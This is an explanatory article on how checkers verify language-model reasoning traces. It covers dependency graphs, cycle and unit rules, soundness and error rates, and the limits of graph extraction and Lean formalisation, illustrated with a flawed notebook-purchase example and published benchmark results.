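# Checking AI reasoning with hand-written rules and learned graph properties, and what can still be guaranteed

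## What a reasoning check is and what it can guarantee

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out their working, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer a hard question. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide each case into a query, a trace and an answer. To examine a trace, evaluators split it into steps, often at the ends of sentences. A *checker*, which many papers call a verifier, is any program or model that accepts, rejects or scores a trace. Developers use checkers to choose among several attempts at the same question and to reward good reasoning during training, so an unreliable checker can do harm well beyond a single misjudged trace.

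Some checkers apply rules that a person wrote down exactly. Others apply a score that a model learned from examples, without anyone stating the criterion. People call both "verification", although they can prove quite different things about each.

### The notebook trace

Take a short word problem. A notebook costs 4 dollars and a pen costs 1 dollar. Dana buys two notebooks and five pens and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? Suppose a model answers in six steps:

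1. Two notebooks at 4 dollars each cost 8 dollars.
2. 8 dollars plus 5 pens makes 13 dollars.
3. The shop's prices already include sales tax.
4. So the bill is 13 dollars, which must be right because it leaves 7 dollars in change.
5. 20 dollars minus 13 dollars is 7 dollars.
6. Dana gets 7 dollars in change.

This notebook trace reaches the right answer, so a checker that compares only the final figure with an answer key would accept it, although three of its six steps are faulty. Step 2 adds dollars to pens and gets 13 only because each pen costs one dollar. If pens cost 2 dollars each, the same working would still give 7 dollars in change, but the correct change would be 2 dollars. Step 3 makes a reasonable-sounding claim about tax, but the problem contains nothing about tax, and American shops mostly add it at the till. Step 4 is circular because it uses the change to justify the bill,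 and step 5 then calculates the change from the bill.

*PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for checkers in mathematics and engineering, has a separate group of solutions like this one, with a correct result but a flawed derivation. These solutions matter because outside a test there is usually no answer key, so a person who asks a model a new question has only the trace to judge. The steps also show where to look when something goes wrong. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a mark of right or wrong gives little help with that. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) write in *VeriCoT* that users in law or medicine care about the path to an answer as much as about the answer.

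A checker of this sort examines only the written argument, not whether the model reached its answer by that reasoning. Researchers usually discuss the latter as faithfulness, though Lee and Hockenmaier found that the word is also used for several other things.

### Two rules and a judgement

Drawing the notebook trace as a *dependency graph* makes it easier to apply rules to it. The graph has one node for each step and an arrow from each step to the steps that rely on it. Arrows run from 1 to 2, from 2 and 3 to 4, from 4 to 5, from 5 back to 4, and from 5 to 6.

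The circular argument is now a loop in the drawing, so the rule "no cycles" catches it. A program can apply this rule by repeatedly deleting every step that has no incoming arrow, along with its outgoing arrows. On the notebook trace, this removes steps 1 and 3, then step 2, and then stops because steps 4, 5 and 6 each still have an incoming arrow. If the procedure deletes every step, the graph had no cycle, because a step on a cycle always keeps the arrow from the step before it and is never deleted. If the procedure stops early, the graph has a cycle. Every remaining step has an arrow from another remaining step or from itself, so we can keep following arrows backwards, and with finitely many steps we must eventually return to one we have already visited. This argument holds for every finite graph. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) enforces a slightly stricter rule, that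 a step may cite only claims from earlier steps, so step 4 fails as soon as it cites step 5.

A checker can catch the sum of dollars and pens by attaching a unit to every quantity and rejecting any addition or subtraction whose terms have different units. Step 2 fails this check. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) uses a rule of this kind, and one of its worked examples shows how the rule depends on correct labels. Joseph spends 500 dollars in May and 60 dollars less in June. The solution gives the correct total, 940, but the stricter version of Perrier's checker rejects it for subtracting a count from a sum of money. Perrier presents this as catching a bad step, but the problem gives the 60 in dollars. The model that turned the problem into labelled quantities had tagged it as a count, and the rule correctly rejected the units it was given. Even an exact rule can therefore give the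 wrong result if the graph is drawn or labelled incorrectly.

Step 3 is harder to check. A rule that rejects any step with no incoming arrow, unless it restates the problem, would flag the claim about tax. It would also flag "a week has seven days", which many good solutions depend on, so somebody has to decide which unstated claims a reader may take for granted. Feng and colleagues meet the same difficulty with a more complex method. They translate each step into formal logic and use a solver, a program that decides whether one formula follows from others, to test it against a list of premises. The solver determines whether the step follows from the premises, but not whether the premises are true. Since the list might include "the sky is purple", to use their example, they have a language model judge the premises. Competent readers could well disagree about step 3, because schoolbook problems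 ignore sales tax but real American shops charge it.

This kind of judgement can be based on a learned score instead. People label many steps as supported or unsupported, and a model is trained on the labels. If the model works on the dependency graph, the result is a *learned graph property*. A common choice of model is a *graph neural network* (GNN), which represents each step as a list of numbers, updates each list several times using the lists of neighbouring steps, and then uses the lists to compute a score for every step or for the whole graph. Step 3, which has nothing supporting it and introduces a subject unrelated to the problem, might score 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold, say 0.5, then turns the score into a verdict. Any criterion for support is implicit in the model's fitted numbers rather than written down by a person.

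### Specifications and errors

A *specification* is the exact statement of what a checker has to establish. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) treats it as a logical predicate, which is true or false for any given case. "The graph has no cycle" is a specification, but "the reasoning is good" is not one until someone defines "good".

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an input that violates its specification, and *complete* if it never rejects one that meets it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The deletion procedure above is both sound and complete for the specification "no cycles".

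Neither soundness nor completeness implies that the accepted traces are correct. If steps 2 and 4 of the notebook trace are repaired and step 3 is left unchanged, both rules accept the trace. Both rules are sound, but the trace is still faulty for a reader who wants support for every claim. *False acceptance* means passing a wrong trace, and *false rejection* means turning down a correct one, judged by the standard the user cares about. Papers often mix these terms with soundness and completeness. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) calls it a soundness error when a checker accepts an incorrect step and a completeness error when it flags a correct one, with an expert's opinion as the standard. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) instead uses completeness to mean the assurance that no candidate was missed. For example, putting 3 into the equation x² = 9 confirms that 3 is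 a solution but does not reveal −3.

Some invented counts show how the errors relate. Suppose a checker goes through 1,000 traces, of which 800 are correct.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 760 | 40 (false rejections) | 800 |
| Wrong traces | 10 (false acceptances) | 190 | 200 |

The checker accepts 10 of the 200 wrong traces, a false acceptance rate of 5%, and rejects 40 of the 800 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 5%. A user who sees only accepted traces probably wants to know how many of those are wrong, which here is 10 out of 770, or about 1.3%. In a batch with 800 wrong traces and 200 correct ones, the same checker with the same two rates would accept 40 wrong traces and 190 correct ones, so about 17% of the traces it accepts would be wrong.

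The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Balcan and colleagues observe that a system that accepts a bad step may build on it, while one that rejects a good step can often just ask for another attempt. Error rates for single steps also differ from those for whole traces. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) defines a solution as correct if and only if every step in it is correct. A step-by-step checker that rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, therefore rejects about 11% of correct six-step traces, since 0.98^6 is roughly 0.886.

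### Three things called verification

A *deductive guarantee* is a proof that a statement holds for every input in a stated class. The argument about deleting steps is one. It needs no test data, and it holds for unseen graphs, including ones designed to cause errors. It can still fail a user in three ways. First, the program may not match the proof. Even mature proof checkers have had bugs that let invalid proofs through, as Bąba and Chudziak (2026) note in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*. Second, the graph may not match the text. Third, the specification may be wrong, and Yin thinks the first question to ask about any scheme is where its specification came from. If a language model writes both the reasoning and the statement to be proved, a valid proof may establish something nobody needed.

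Some deductive guarantees are probabilistic. In an interactive proof, a checker asks randomly chosen questions of a party that may be lying. *Trust but Verify* (2026) states that if a false claim survives each round with probability at most q < 1, it survives T rounds with probability at most q^T. If q is one half, the chance of surviving twenty rounds is less than one in a million. The probability comes from the checker's own random choices, so the bound can hold however the other party answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) derives a bound on false acceptance without assuming that the model is honest. Such bounds still require a checker that catches errors at the stated rate in every round. A language model may not do this, so *Trust but Verify* makes only an empirical claim about its own model-based checker.

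A *statistical guarantee* is a proven bound on how often an error occurs, valid if new cases are drawn the same way as the cases used to compute it. Suppose a checker rejects every trace in a random sample of 300 wrong traces of the kind it will be used on. If it accepted 1% or more of such traces, the chance of it rejecting all 300 would be at most 0.99^300, a little under 5%. So its false acceptance rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. Labelled cases used this way and kept out of training form a *calibration set*.

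That bound no longer holds when new traces stop resembling the old ones. Harder questions, a switch to another model, or the checker itself can cause this. Balcan and colleagues build their theory around the last case, in which a model responds to the checker's feedback and its traces drift away from any fixed distribution. Wrong labels also invalidate the calculation. Even when every condition holds, the bound applies to a rate over many traces and guarantees nothing about any particular trace.

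*Measured accuracy* is the share of correct verdicts on a test set. In the table it is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, while a program that accepted everything would score 80%. The figure describes only those 1,000 traces and guarantees nothing about the next one. The same counts could often support a statistical guarantee if someone had drawn the traces at random from the intended use and calculated the bound. Without those steps, the figure has no stated conditions, so a user cannot tell when it has stopped applying, which may happen with a new subject or an unfamiliar style of writing.

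### Exact about what?

Bąba and Chudziak sort the properties of a graph by how they can be checked. A short program can check structural properties such as cycles. If the graph is written in a formal system, a solver can check the properties that follow from that system. The rest require judgement about language and context. Exact checks cover only the properties that somebody has declared, and adding rules extends that coverage only a little. For example, a rule against unsupported claims about tax won't catch an unsupported claim about delivery charges, which the next trace may contain.

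A learned score may well catch the delivery charges, because unsupported claims have features in common that examples can convey but nobody knows how to write down. However, there is no specification against which to prove the score sound. The closest substitute is that a step is supported when a competent reader would say so, and the theory of Balcan and colleagues assumes such an expert. No program can evaluate that statement, so the scores can only be compared with the reader's answers on a sample of steps. This gives an error rate, which at best carries a statistical guarantee. *Position* (2026), a paper on certified answers to constraint problems such as puzzles and schedules, similarly argues that soundness becomes a matter of probability when a learned judge replaces a sound symbolic checker.

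Zhong and colleagues accept this division and build their system on it. A program checks the arithmetic and the dependencies, and a language model audits the inferences that are hard to formalise. When a trace passes, its arithmetic and dependencies have been proven correct, but its other inferences rest on the model's judgement.

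## Turning written reasoning into a graph

A language model writes its reasoning as text, so a person or program has to turn the trace into a dependency graph before a rule can apply to it. This means deciding where each step begins and ends, which steps rely on which, and what kinds of reliance to distinguish. Any of these decisions can leave a fault in the text out of the graph.

### Where to cut

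The simplest way to split written reasoning into steps is at paragraph breaks. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each sentence or line as a step, and splits it further when its clauses serve different purposes. In "so x is 17, but I should check", the first clause makes a claim that may be wrong, while the second only states a plan.

An annotator can defensibly draw step 4 of the notebook trace in several ways, and only some of them produce a loop. The step puts the bill at 13 dollars and supports that figure by citing the 7 dollars in change. Drawn as a single node, it forms a loop with step 5. If the annotator splits it into the bill and the defence of the bill, the loop remains if an arrow runs from the defence to the bill. An annotator who reads the defence as a comment on a figure that step 2 already supports will draw that arrow the other way, which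 removes the loop. Merging steps 4 and 5 into one node also removes it, because the circular reasoning is then contained within that node.

Language models divide reasoning into steps differently from people. A fuller version of the scheme, by Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), also titled *ReasoningFlow*, has a program split the trace into paragraphs before a model divides them further. Models that received a whole trace at once often returned steps that did not match the original wording or ran to more than 10,000 characters. In 95.6% of the mismatches between the model and a human annotator, one had split a sentence that the other left whole, and the model was usually the one that split it. Lee and colleagues conclude that the overall structure hardly changes, but they base this on looking at examples, and a single split can change the result of a rule about loops.

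### Which steps to link

A trace with N steps has N(N−1)/2 pairs that might need an arrow. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, averaged 455.6 steps on competition mathematics problems, which gives more than 100,000 pairs for a trace of that length. The task is to find the fewer than 1% of pairs that need an arrow, since the average step in these graphs has only one or two incoming arrows.

The 2025 version of ReasoningFlow has two rules for drawing arrows between steps. First, a step must have arrows from the earlier steps that show what its pronouns and symbols refer to, so that a reader could judge the step from those earlier steps alone. Second, if the same statement appears several times in the trace, the arrow starts from the one that the step's wording points to, or from the earliest if the wording doesn't point to one. The 2026 version requires a minimal complete set of premises, meaning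 enough to judge the step and none that could be left out.

Both versions allow arrows only from earlier steps to later ones, since a model generates its text from left to right. This excludes the arrow from step 5 back to step 4 and makes cycles impossible. Every trace, including the notebook trace, would therefore pass the rule "no cycles". The rule can detect circular arguments only if the scheme lets someone record backward references.

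### What kinds of link to allow

A plain dependency graph has one kind of arrow, while ReasoningFlow has 14 and also labels the steps. In the 2026 version, the step labels include Reasoning, Planning, Fact, Assumption and Reflection. Most arrows show how a step follows from premises or carries out a plan. Others connect a remark such as "this seems off" to the step it is about, or link distant steps that support or contradict each other.

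A checker uses these labels to decide which steps a rule should apply to. A proof by contradiction starts from a claim that its writer believes to be false, so a rule that rejects false claims has to treat an Assumption differently from a Fact. A plan makes no claim, so the rule does not apply to it. Lee and colleagues report that leading models trained to score individual steps placed 24 to 51% of the errors they flagged on Planning or Reflection steps, which cannot be erroneous under the scheme's definitions. More labels also give annotators more chances to disagree. One annotator labelled a sentence about using the midpoint formula as Reasoning and another as Planning, and such a disagreement often changes the label on the arrow as well.

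### Who draws the graph

For the 2025 version, Lee and colleagues annotated 30 traces entirely by hand. QwQ-32B-Preview had written them in answer to 15 mathematics, 8 chemistry and 7 physics problems, and they averaged about 44 steps each. The most common arrow, from a premise to its conclusion, made up 41% of all arrows. They gave no measure of agreement for this version. The 2026 version has 31 hand-annotated traces, and two people worked separately on each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), was 0.885 for step labels and 0.919 for arrows. These figures are high, but they do not cover disagreement about where steps begin and end, because both annotators started from the same division into steps, made by one of the authors. The annotators had also helped create the scheme, and other people using the written guide might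 agree less.

Language models are much cheaper. Lee and colleagues paid about 2,600 dollars to annotate 1,260 traces with them, or roughly two dollars a trace. To choose the models, they compared five with the human annotations using the F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of drawn arrows that are right) with *recall* (the share of right arrows that the model drew). Google's Gemini-3-Flash did best on step labels, with 0.865, and Gemini-3.1-Pro did best on arrows and their labels together, with only 0.646. For 30 traces, a person corrected the machine's graphs instead of drawing new ones, and the machine's arrows scored 0.869 against the corrected versions. Lee and colleagues expect the score would be lower against graphs drawn from scratch. Someone checking a plausible graph may easily overlook a missing arrow.

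Arrows are easier to find when they show only which earlier steps each step depends on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) presents PARC, a method that asks a model for only these dependencies. In one set of tests, GPT-4o found 91 to 93% of the premises, and between a quarter and a third of the premises it named were not in the reference annotation. If a model independently missed each of the notebook graph's six arrows with probability 8%, it would draw all six only about 61% of the time (0.92^6 ≈ 0.606).

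A small entailment classifier, a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, takes even less compute, which matters with 100,000 pairs to examine. However, checking one pair at a time suits reasoning poorly, because a step may need several premises together. Step 5 of the notebook trace, for example, follows from the 20-dollar note and the 13-dollar bill combined, but not from either alone. A classifier can take several premises at once, but the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of pairs.

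Mistakes in the graph can also distort research that uses it. Lee and colleagues find that 79.6% of erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces have no connection to the final answer, which suggests that most errors are harmless. A missing arrow can make a harmful error look harmless, so the true share could be lower, although invented arrows would have the opposite effect.

### Graph of Verification

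*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that can work with either single steps or larger pieces of text. Its graph has three types of node: foundational elements (premises, axioms and facts), inferred statements (intermediate results) and terminal statements (final conclusions). An arrow runs from each statement to those that use it as a direct premise.

The checker first sorts the nodes into a topological order, where every statement comes after its premises, and then goes through them in that order. A language model checks each foundational element against the problem or established knowledge. For any other statement, the model receives premises that have already passed and checks whether the statement follows from them. The process stops at the first failure, so a trace passes only if every statement does. A topological order exists only for a graph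 without cycles, so this checker, like ReasoningFlow, assumes that the argument is not circular.

Single statements suit formal work, where the divisions between them are clear. For prose, Fang and colleagues use *node blocks*, groups of consecutive statements that the model judges together. A block must form a coherent unit, such as a paragraph or a lemma, and cannot rely on a later block. Its premises are everything outside the block that its statements depend on. If one block covers the whole trace, the method is the same as asking a model to check the solution in one pass.

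In the first benchmark, the graph is already known from how the problems are built. A program starts with a row of up to eight four-digit numbers and adds each neighbouring pair to make the next row, until one number is left. It made 500 of these triangles for each size and changed a digit in about half of them. The score, also called F1 here, combines the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts with the share of faulty ones in which it finds the first error. With eight starting numbers, and so 28 additions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 when it checked everything at once and 98.1 when it checked each sum separately. With two starting numbers, and so only one sum, checking everything at once scored slightly higher, 99.6 against 98.7.

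ProcessBench is a harder test because its solutions are in ordinary prose. People have marked the first wrong paragraph in each faulty solution. Fang and colleagues used 400 solutions to school-level problems (GSM8K), 1,000 to harder ones (MATH) and 1,000 to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench).

| Checking model | Problems | One pass | PARC | Graph of Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | GSM8K | 59.8 | 70.0 | 78.1 |
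| Qwen2.5-32B | MATH | 49.4 | 66.5 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | OlympiadBench | 35.9 | not given | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | GSM8K | 75.6 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH | 60.7 | 66.5 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | OlympiadBench | 48.9 | not given | 62.2 |

The gains are large, but they often come with more false rejections. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 90.0% of the correct olympiad solutions when it checked each one in a single pass, but only 64.6% with Graph of Verification, presumably because every paragraph of a solution has to pass a separate check. The comparison with PARC is also less direct than it looks in the table. PARC's code was not available, so Fang and colleagues took its scores from a public rebuttal by its authors.

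In the ProcessBench runs, Graph of Verification extracted no arrows. The model judged each paragraph using all the earlier accepted paragraphs as context. Fang and colleagues chose this because they consider extracting premises from prose fragile, and their scores give some support to that view. The result is awkward for a rule-based checker, since rules about cycles or unsupported steps need those arrows.

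### An exact check on the wrong graph

The deletion procedure provably finds every cycle in a graph. The proof extends to the text only if the text's reasoning is circular exactly when its graph has a cycle, which the proof does not establish.

Suppose 1,000 traces each contain one circular argument, and the drawing program omits an arrow from the circle in 5% of them. The rule rejects 950 traces and accepts 50. Rerunning it on the same graphs, or using any other exact test for cycles, gives the same 50 false acceptances. The rule is sound and complete for its specification, but the whole checker still accepts 5% of circular arguments, entirely because of drawing errors. The drawing program can also invent arrows that create cycles in the graphs of good traces. The rule then rejects those traces because it correctly finds cycles in their graphs.

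The 5% in this example is the rate of lost faults, which may differ a lot from the rate of lost arrows. The loop in the notebook trace needs two arrows, so a program that missed each arrow independently 8% of the time would lose the loop about 15% of the time. A scheme that allows only forward arrows always loses the loop, even if it draws every forward arrow correctly. Average accuracy over all arrows is therefore a poor measure of how well a program draws the few that a rule depends on.

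### The same gap in formal proof

Mathematicians face this problem even with a much stricter checker. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its kernel, a small core program, checks that a proof establishes the theorem as stated in Lean. But someone must first translate the original problem into Lean, and the kernel doesn't check that translation.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), an October survey of 58 studies of checker errors, cites an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings. The audit, reported in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), ran automatic tests on 13 published versions of miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench, about 10,000 problems in all. The versions overlap, so the same problem can count several times, and a finding is often only a warning that the tests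 could not rule out a hazard such as division by zero. Dividing findings by problems therefore does not give an error rate. For 398 findings, 208 of them in ProverBench, the tests produced a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong, for instance that the statement was unprovable or its assumptions contradictory.

Many of the hazards come from conventions that look harmless. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, and 2 divided by 0 is also 0, so a formula can match the textbook symbol for symbol and mean something else. Other translations dropped part of the task, such as the requirement to say when an inequality becomes an equality. An early CombiBench statement had contradictory assumptions, and since anything follows from a contradiction, it had a trivial proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe how an AI system called Aristotle settled a problem of the mathematician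 Paul Erdős in a weaker form than he had intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found an easy proof.

Such faults can raise or lower a benchmark score. Two proving models had solved none of 20 problems with certified defects. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Repairing ProofNet statements that had been too weak lowered the scores.

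Automatic tests probably find only a small share of the defects. They certified five among the 371 statements in the original ProofNet. *Ground False*, a separate audit of 367 ProofNet formalisations, judged 104 to be mathematically false and another 100 to be unfaithful to their source in some other way, a total of 56%. The two audits may have used different versions of ProofNet, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

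Mistranslation also affects systems that do both the translation and the proving. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) had models translate competition problems into Lean and then prove them. Published accuracies were 97% for translation and 69% for proving, which would give about 67% combined if the rates carried over and the errors were independent. The best combination reached about 36%, and the researchers attribute much of the shortfall to formal statements that differed from the original problems.

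### Measuring the translation error

Agreement between annotators is the most common measure. It shows whether a scheme is clear enough for two people to apply it the same way, but both can still make the same mistake, especially if they trained on the same guide. Average agreement can also be high even when agreement is poor on rare cases, including the occasional backward references needed for a rule about cycles. For formal statements, even the standard is uncertain, since *Ground False* describes judgements of faithfulness as subjective and without a settled consensus.

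Another method is to have someone who has not seen the original translate the graph or formal statement back into words, which a second person or a model then compares with the source. This should expose a dropped condition, unless the translator supplies it from habit. It is weaker at catching errors caused by Lean's subtraction, because "a minus b" comes back as "a minus b" although the formal meaning has changed. The comparison can also go wrong. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for mismatches between problems and their Lean statements, it found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of the mismatches it reported were real. Such a check is useful for deciding what an expert should read first, but far too unreliable for a final verdict.

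An independent second translation can lower the error as well as measure it. If two programs each lose 5% of circular arguments, and their misses are independent, a checker that rejects a trace when either graph has a cycle would miss only 0.25% of them. It would also reject more good traces, because an invented cycle in either graph is enough. But if both programs fail on the same wording, the second graph adds nothing and the miss rate stays at 5%. Models do share errors when they act as judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. With formal statements, disagreement is also hard to interpret. Two versions of a ProofNet exercise define a "perfect set" differently. Mathematicians treat the definitions as interchangeable, but in Lean someone has to prove that they are equivalent before either can replace the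 other.

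## Writing rules by hand: what they settle and what they miss

Someone still has to decide which properties to test after a trace has been fully mapped as a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow for each dependency. Bąba and Chudziak divide properties by whether a program, a solver or a reader can check them. They developed this division for argument graphs, which are closely related to dependency graphs. In an argument graph, the nodes are statements and the arrows show which statements support or attack others.

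### Three classes of property

Bąba and Chudziak call a property *structural* if the graph and its declared format are enough to determine whether it holds. For instance, each node must have its required fields, no two nodes may share an identifier, no arrow may refer to a missing node (a *dangling reference*), and the support arrows may not form a cycle. A program can also report exactly where such a property fails.

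A *semantic* property depends on the formal system behind the graph. In a logic, one such property is that the conclusion follows from the premises. In argumentation theory, the corresponding property is that a claim survives the attacks on it. One standard procedure accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats until nothing changes. If B attacks A and C attacks B, the procedure accepts C, rejects B and accepts A. This result is exact for the given attacks, but the procedure would accept A even if C were nonsense.

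Bąba and Chudziak use the term *subsymbolic* for properties that need a reader's judgement, such as whether a premise supports a claim or whether the graph captures what the text meant. They propose starting with exact checks that need little compute, then running a solver, then a language model, and leaving to people only what the model cannot settle. They have not built the solver stage, so their evidence concerns structural checks and a language-model reviewer.

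### A reviewer and a validator

Their experiment started with 112 short argumentative texts that people had annotated with complete graphs. The researchers made 404 defective copies of these graphs, each with one defect: a missing required field (111), a duplicated identifier (111), a reference to a missing node (112) or a cycle of support (70). An ordinary program, the validator, applied the structural rules. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash acted as the reviewer and examined every graph three times.

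Across three runs, the reviewer flagged 96% of the missing fields, 97% of the cycles and all the other defects at least once. The validator found all 404 defects and took about a millisecond per graph, compared with nearly three seconds for the reviewer. The validator's perfect score was expected, because the defects are defined as violations of the rules it applies.

The validator and the reviewer differed more on the 112 intact graphs. The validator accepted them all, while the reviewer objected to 11 (9.8%) and changed its verdict between identical calls on 6.2%. The reviewer did worse on graphs that contain exceptions, where it sometimes mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. These false objections matter most when defects are rare. If 50 of 1,000 incoming graphs had a structural defect, the reviewer would find about 49 of them and object to about 93 good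 graphs, so roughly two in three of its objections would be wrong.

The sample is small, so 11 objections in 112 is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 17%. The graphs are also small, with three to ten nodes. Bąba and Chudziak cite earlier work in which language models became worse at finding cycles as graphs grew, so the reviewer's high detection rate may not hold for traces with hundreds of steps.

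### The field nobody declared

In a further test, the same model received the correct structure of each text and filled in the details. The format listed the permitted values for the type of statement, the standard of proof and the direction of each argument, and the model used only those values. The format accepted any text for the argument scheme (the pattern an argument follows, such as an appeal to expert opinion), but the model was informally instructed to use names from an established taxonomy. It used names outside the taxonomy for 27 arguments, in 24 of the 112 graphs. One was "undercutter_argument", the name of a kind of attack in a different formalism.

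The validator passed all of these because it had no list to compare them with. Bąba and Chudziak add that the reviewer had no criterion to apply either. They seem to have argued this without testing it, and in the earlier experiment the reviewer had made many sound complaints about schemes. Once someone writes down the permitted names, the fault becomes structural and a program finds it every time. Checking against the list would still miss an argument that is labelled as an appeal to expert opinion but cites no expert.

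A property's class therefore depends partly on what someone has declared. Adding dollars to pens in the notebook trace likewise becomes a structural fault once every number has a unit.

### Reasoning as a typed program

Perrier's typed chain-of-thought attaches such labels to arithmetic reasoning. It draws on the *Curry–Howard correspondence*, a result in logic that matches propositions with types and proofs with programs. A type describes the kind of value a program takes or returns. Under the correspondence, a program that turns any evidence for P into evidence for Q is a proof that P implies Q, so proof assistants such as Lean can check proofs by checking types.

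Perrier's types are much simpler than Lean's. They distinguish natural numbers, integers and fractions, and attach units such as "count" and "dollars". The type of addition specifies only that it takes two numbers and returns a number. Passing this check does not prove that the problem called for addition, or even that the sum is correct.

GPT-5 first reads the problem and writes a short program with premises, operations and an answer. A checker then tests the types and units of each operation. Addition and subtraction need identical units, multiplication by dollars returns dollars, and division by dollars is invalid. Finally, the checker builds a *bipartite* graph, which has two kinds of node and allows arrows only between different kinds. Statement nodes hold values such as "8 dollars", and rule nodes hold operations such as multiplication. Arrows run from the inputs to the operation and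 from the operation to its result.

With N steps in total, and M operations that have to respect units, the checker computes these scores:

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Coverage | steps that pass the type check and enter the graph ÷ N |
| Evidence Validity Rate (EVR) | steps whose rule receives the inputs it requires ÷ N |
| Unit Validity Ratio (UVR) | operations with acceptable units ÷ M |
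| Path Exists (PE) | 1 if a typed path leads from the premises to the conclusion, otherwise 0 |

The system applies one of two gates to these scores. The *relaxed gate* requires an EVR of at least 0.30 and a path. The *strict gate* requires a path, consistent numbers, and both an EVR and a UVR of at least 0.80. GPT-5 writes several programs for each question, and the system returns the most common answer among those that pass the chosen gate. If none passes, it gives no answer.

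### The notebook trace under the gates

As a typed program, the notebook trace has three operations:

- 2 [count] × 4 [dollars] = 8 [dollars]
- 8 [dollars] + 5 [count] = 13
- 20 [dollars] − 13 [dollars] = 7 [dollars]

The translation omits steps 3 and 4 because the calculation never uses the claim about tax and "which must be right because" is not an operation.

In Perrier's worked examples, N counts the operations, and an operation with the wrong units stays in the graph. Coverage and EVR are then both 3/3, and a path leads from the prices to the answer. Only the addition has the wrong units, so UVR is 2/3, or about 0.67. The trace passes the relaxed gate but fails the strict one. However, as Perrier describes the graph, a failed operation gets no result node. The subtraction would then lose one of its inputs and the path would break, so the trace would fail the relaxed gate too.

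The unit rule is exact for a single operation, but the strict gate allows some violations. If the program had two more operations with valid units, UVR would be 4/5, and the strict gate would accept the sum of dollars and pens.

A program can also type-check perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose it omits the pens, computes 2 × 4 = 8 and 20 − 8 = 12, and reports 12 dollars in change. Every score is 1, because Path Exists requires only one route from the premises to the answer, and that route need not include the price of the pens. Every score is also 1 if someone corrects the sum in step 2 but leaves the rest of the prose alone. The strict gate then accepts the program, even though the tax claim and the circular argument remain in the text.

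The unit rules also need more work. To find how many 4-dollar notebooks 20 dollars will buy, a solver divides dollars by dollars, but the rules as Perrier states them forbid this. They also allow multiplying 4 dollars by 20 dollars to get 80 dollars. A better unit rule would fix both cases, but only after a person has noticed them.

### How much the gate adds

Perrier tested the method on 199 school-level problems from GSM8K. The relaxed gate led to a correct answer on 69.8% of them and the strict gate on 54.3%, against 19.6% for the baseline. The baseline was GPT-5 prompted to answer without any working, so the gains over it combine the benefit of writing a typed program with the benefit of checking it.

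We can separate the two using Perrier's counts for individual runs. A run here is one typed program, and "right" describes its final answer.

| | Relaxed gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, right | 511 | 471 |
| Accepted, wrong | 75 | 43 |
| Rejected, right | 251 | 291 |
| Rejected, wrong | 363 | 395 |
| Share of accepted runs that are right | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| False acceptance rate | 17.1% | 9.8% |
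| False rejection rate | 32.9% | 38.2% |

Before any gate was applied, 762 of the 1,200 runs (63.5%) were right, 44 points above the baseline. Runs that pass the relaxed gate are right 24 points more often than the average run, and those that pass the strict gate are right 28 points more often. However, each gate discards more than half of all runs.

The gain shrinks when questions without an answer count as failures. The relaxed gate's 69.8% is about 6 points above the average ungated run, and a majority vote over all the runs might well have matched it. The strict gate's 54.3% is 9 points below the average because it certified a run for only 112 of the 199 questions (56.3%). This trade is reasonable if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, but it does not make the system solve more problems.

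Several of the numbers are hard to reconcile. The stated design of three samples for each of 199 questions gives 597 runs, about half of the 1,200 in the table. The relaxed gate accepted 586 runs on 140 questions, more than four per question, so at least some questions must have had more than three samples. Perrier also reports that a vote over all runs, without the gate, scored 35.7%, although 63.5% of runs were right. For both figures to hold, the correct answer would have to lose the vote on nearly two thirds of the questions while appearing in an average of 43% of the runs on them. This is arithmetically possible but seems very unlikely.

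The thresholds also vary. One passage sets a general criterion of 0.50 for Coverage and 0.60 for EVR, then sets the strict gate's minimum EVR at 0.50. The results and the description of the gates both put that minimum at 0.80. A program with three valid steps out of five would meet the 0.50 minimum but not the 0.80 minimum.

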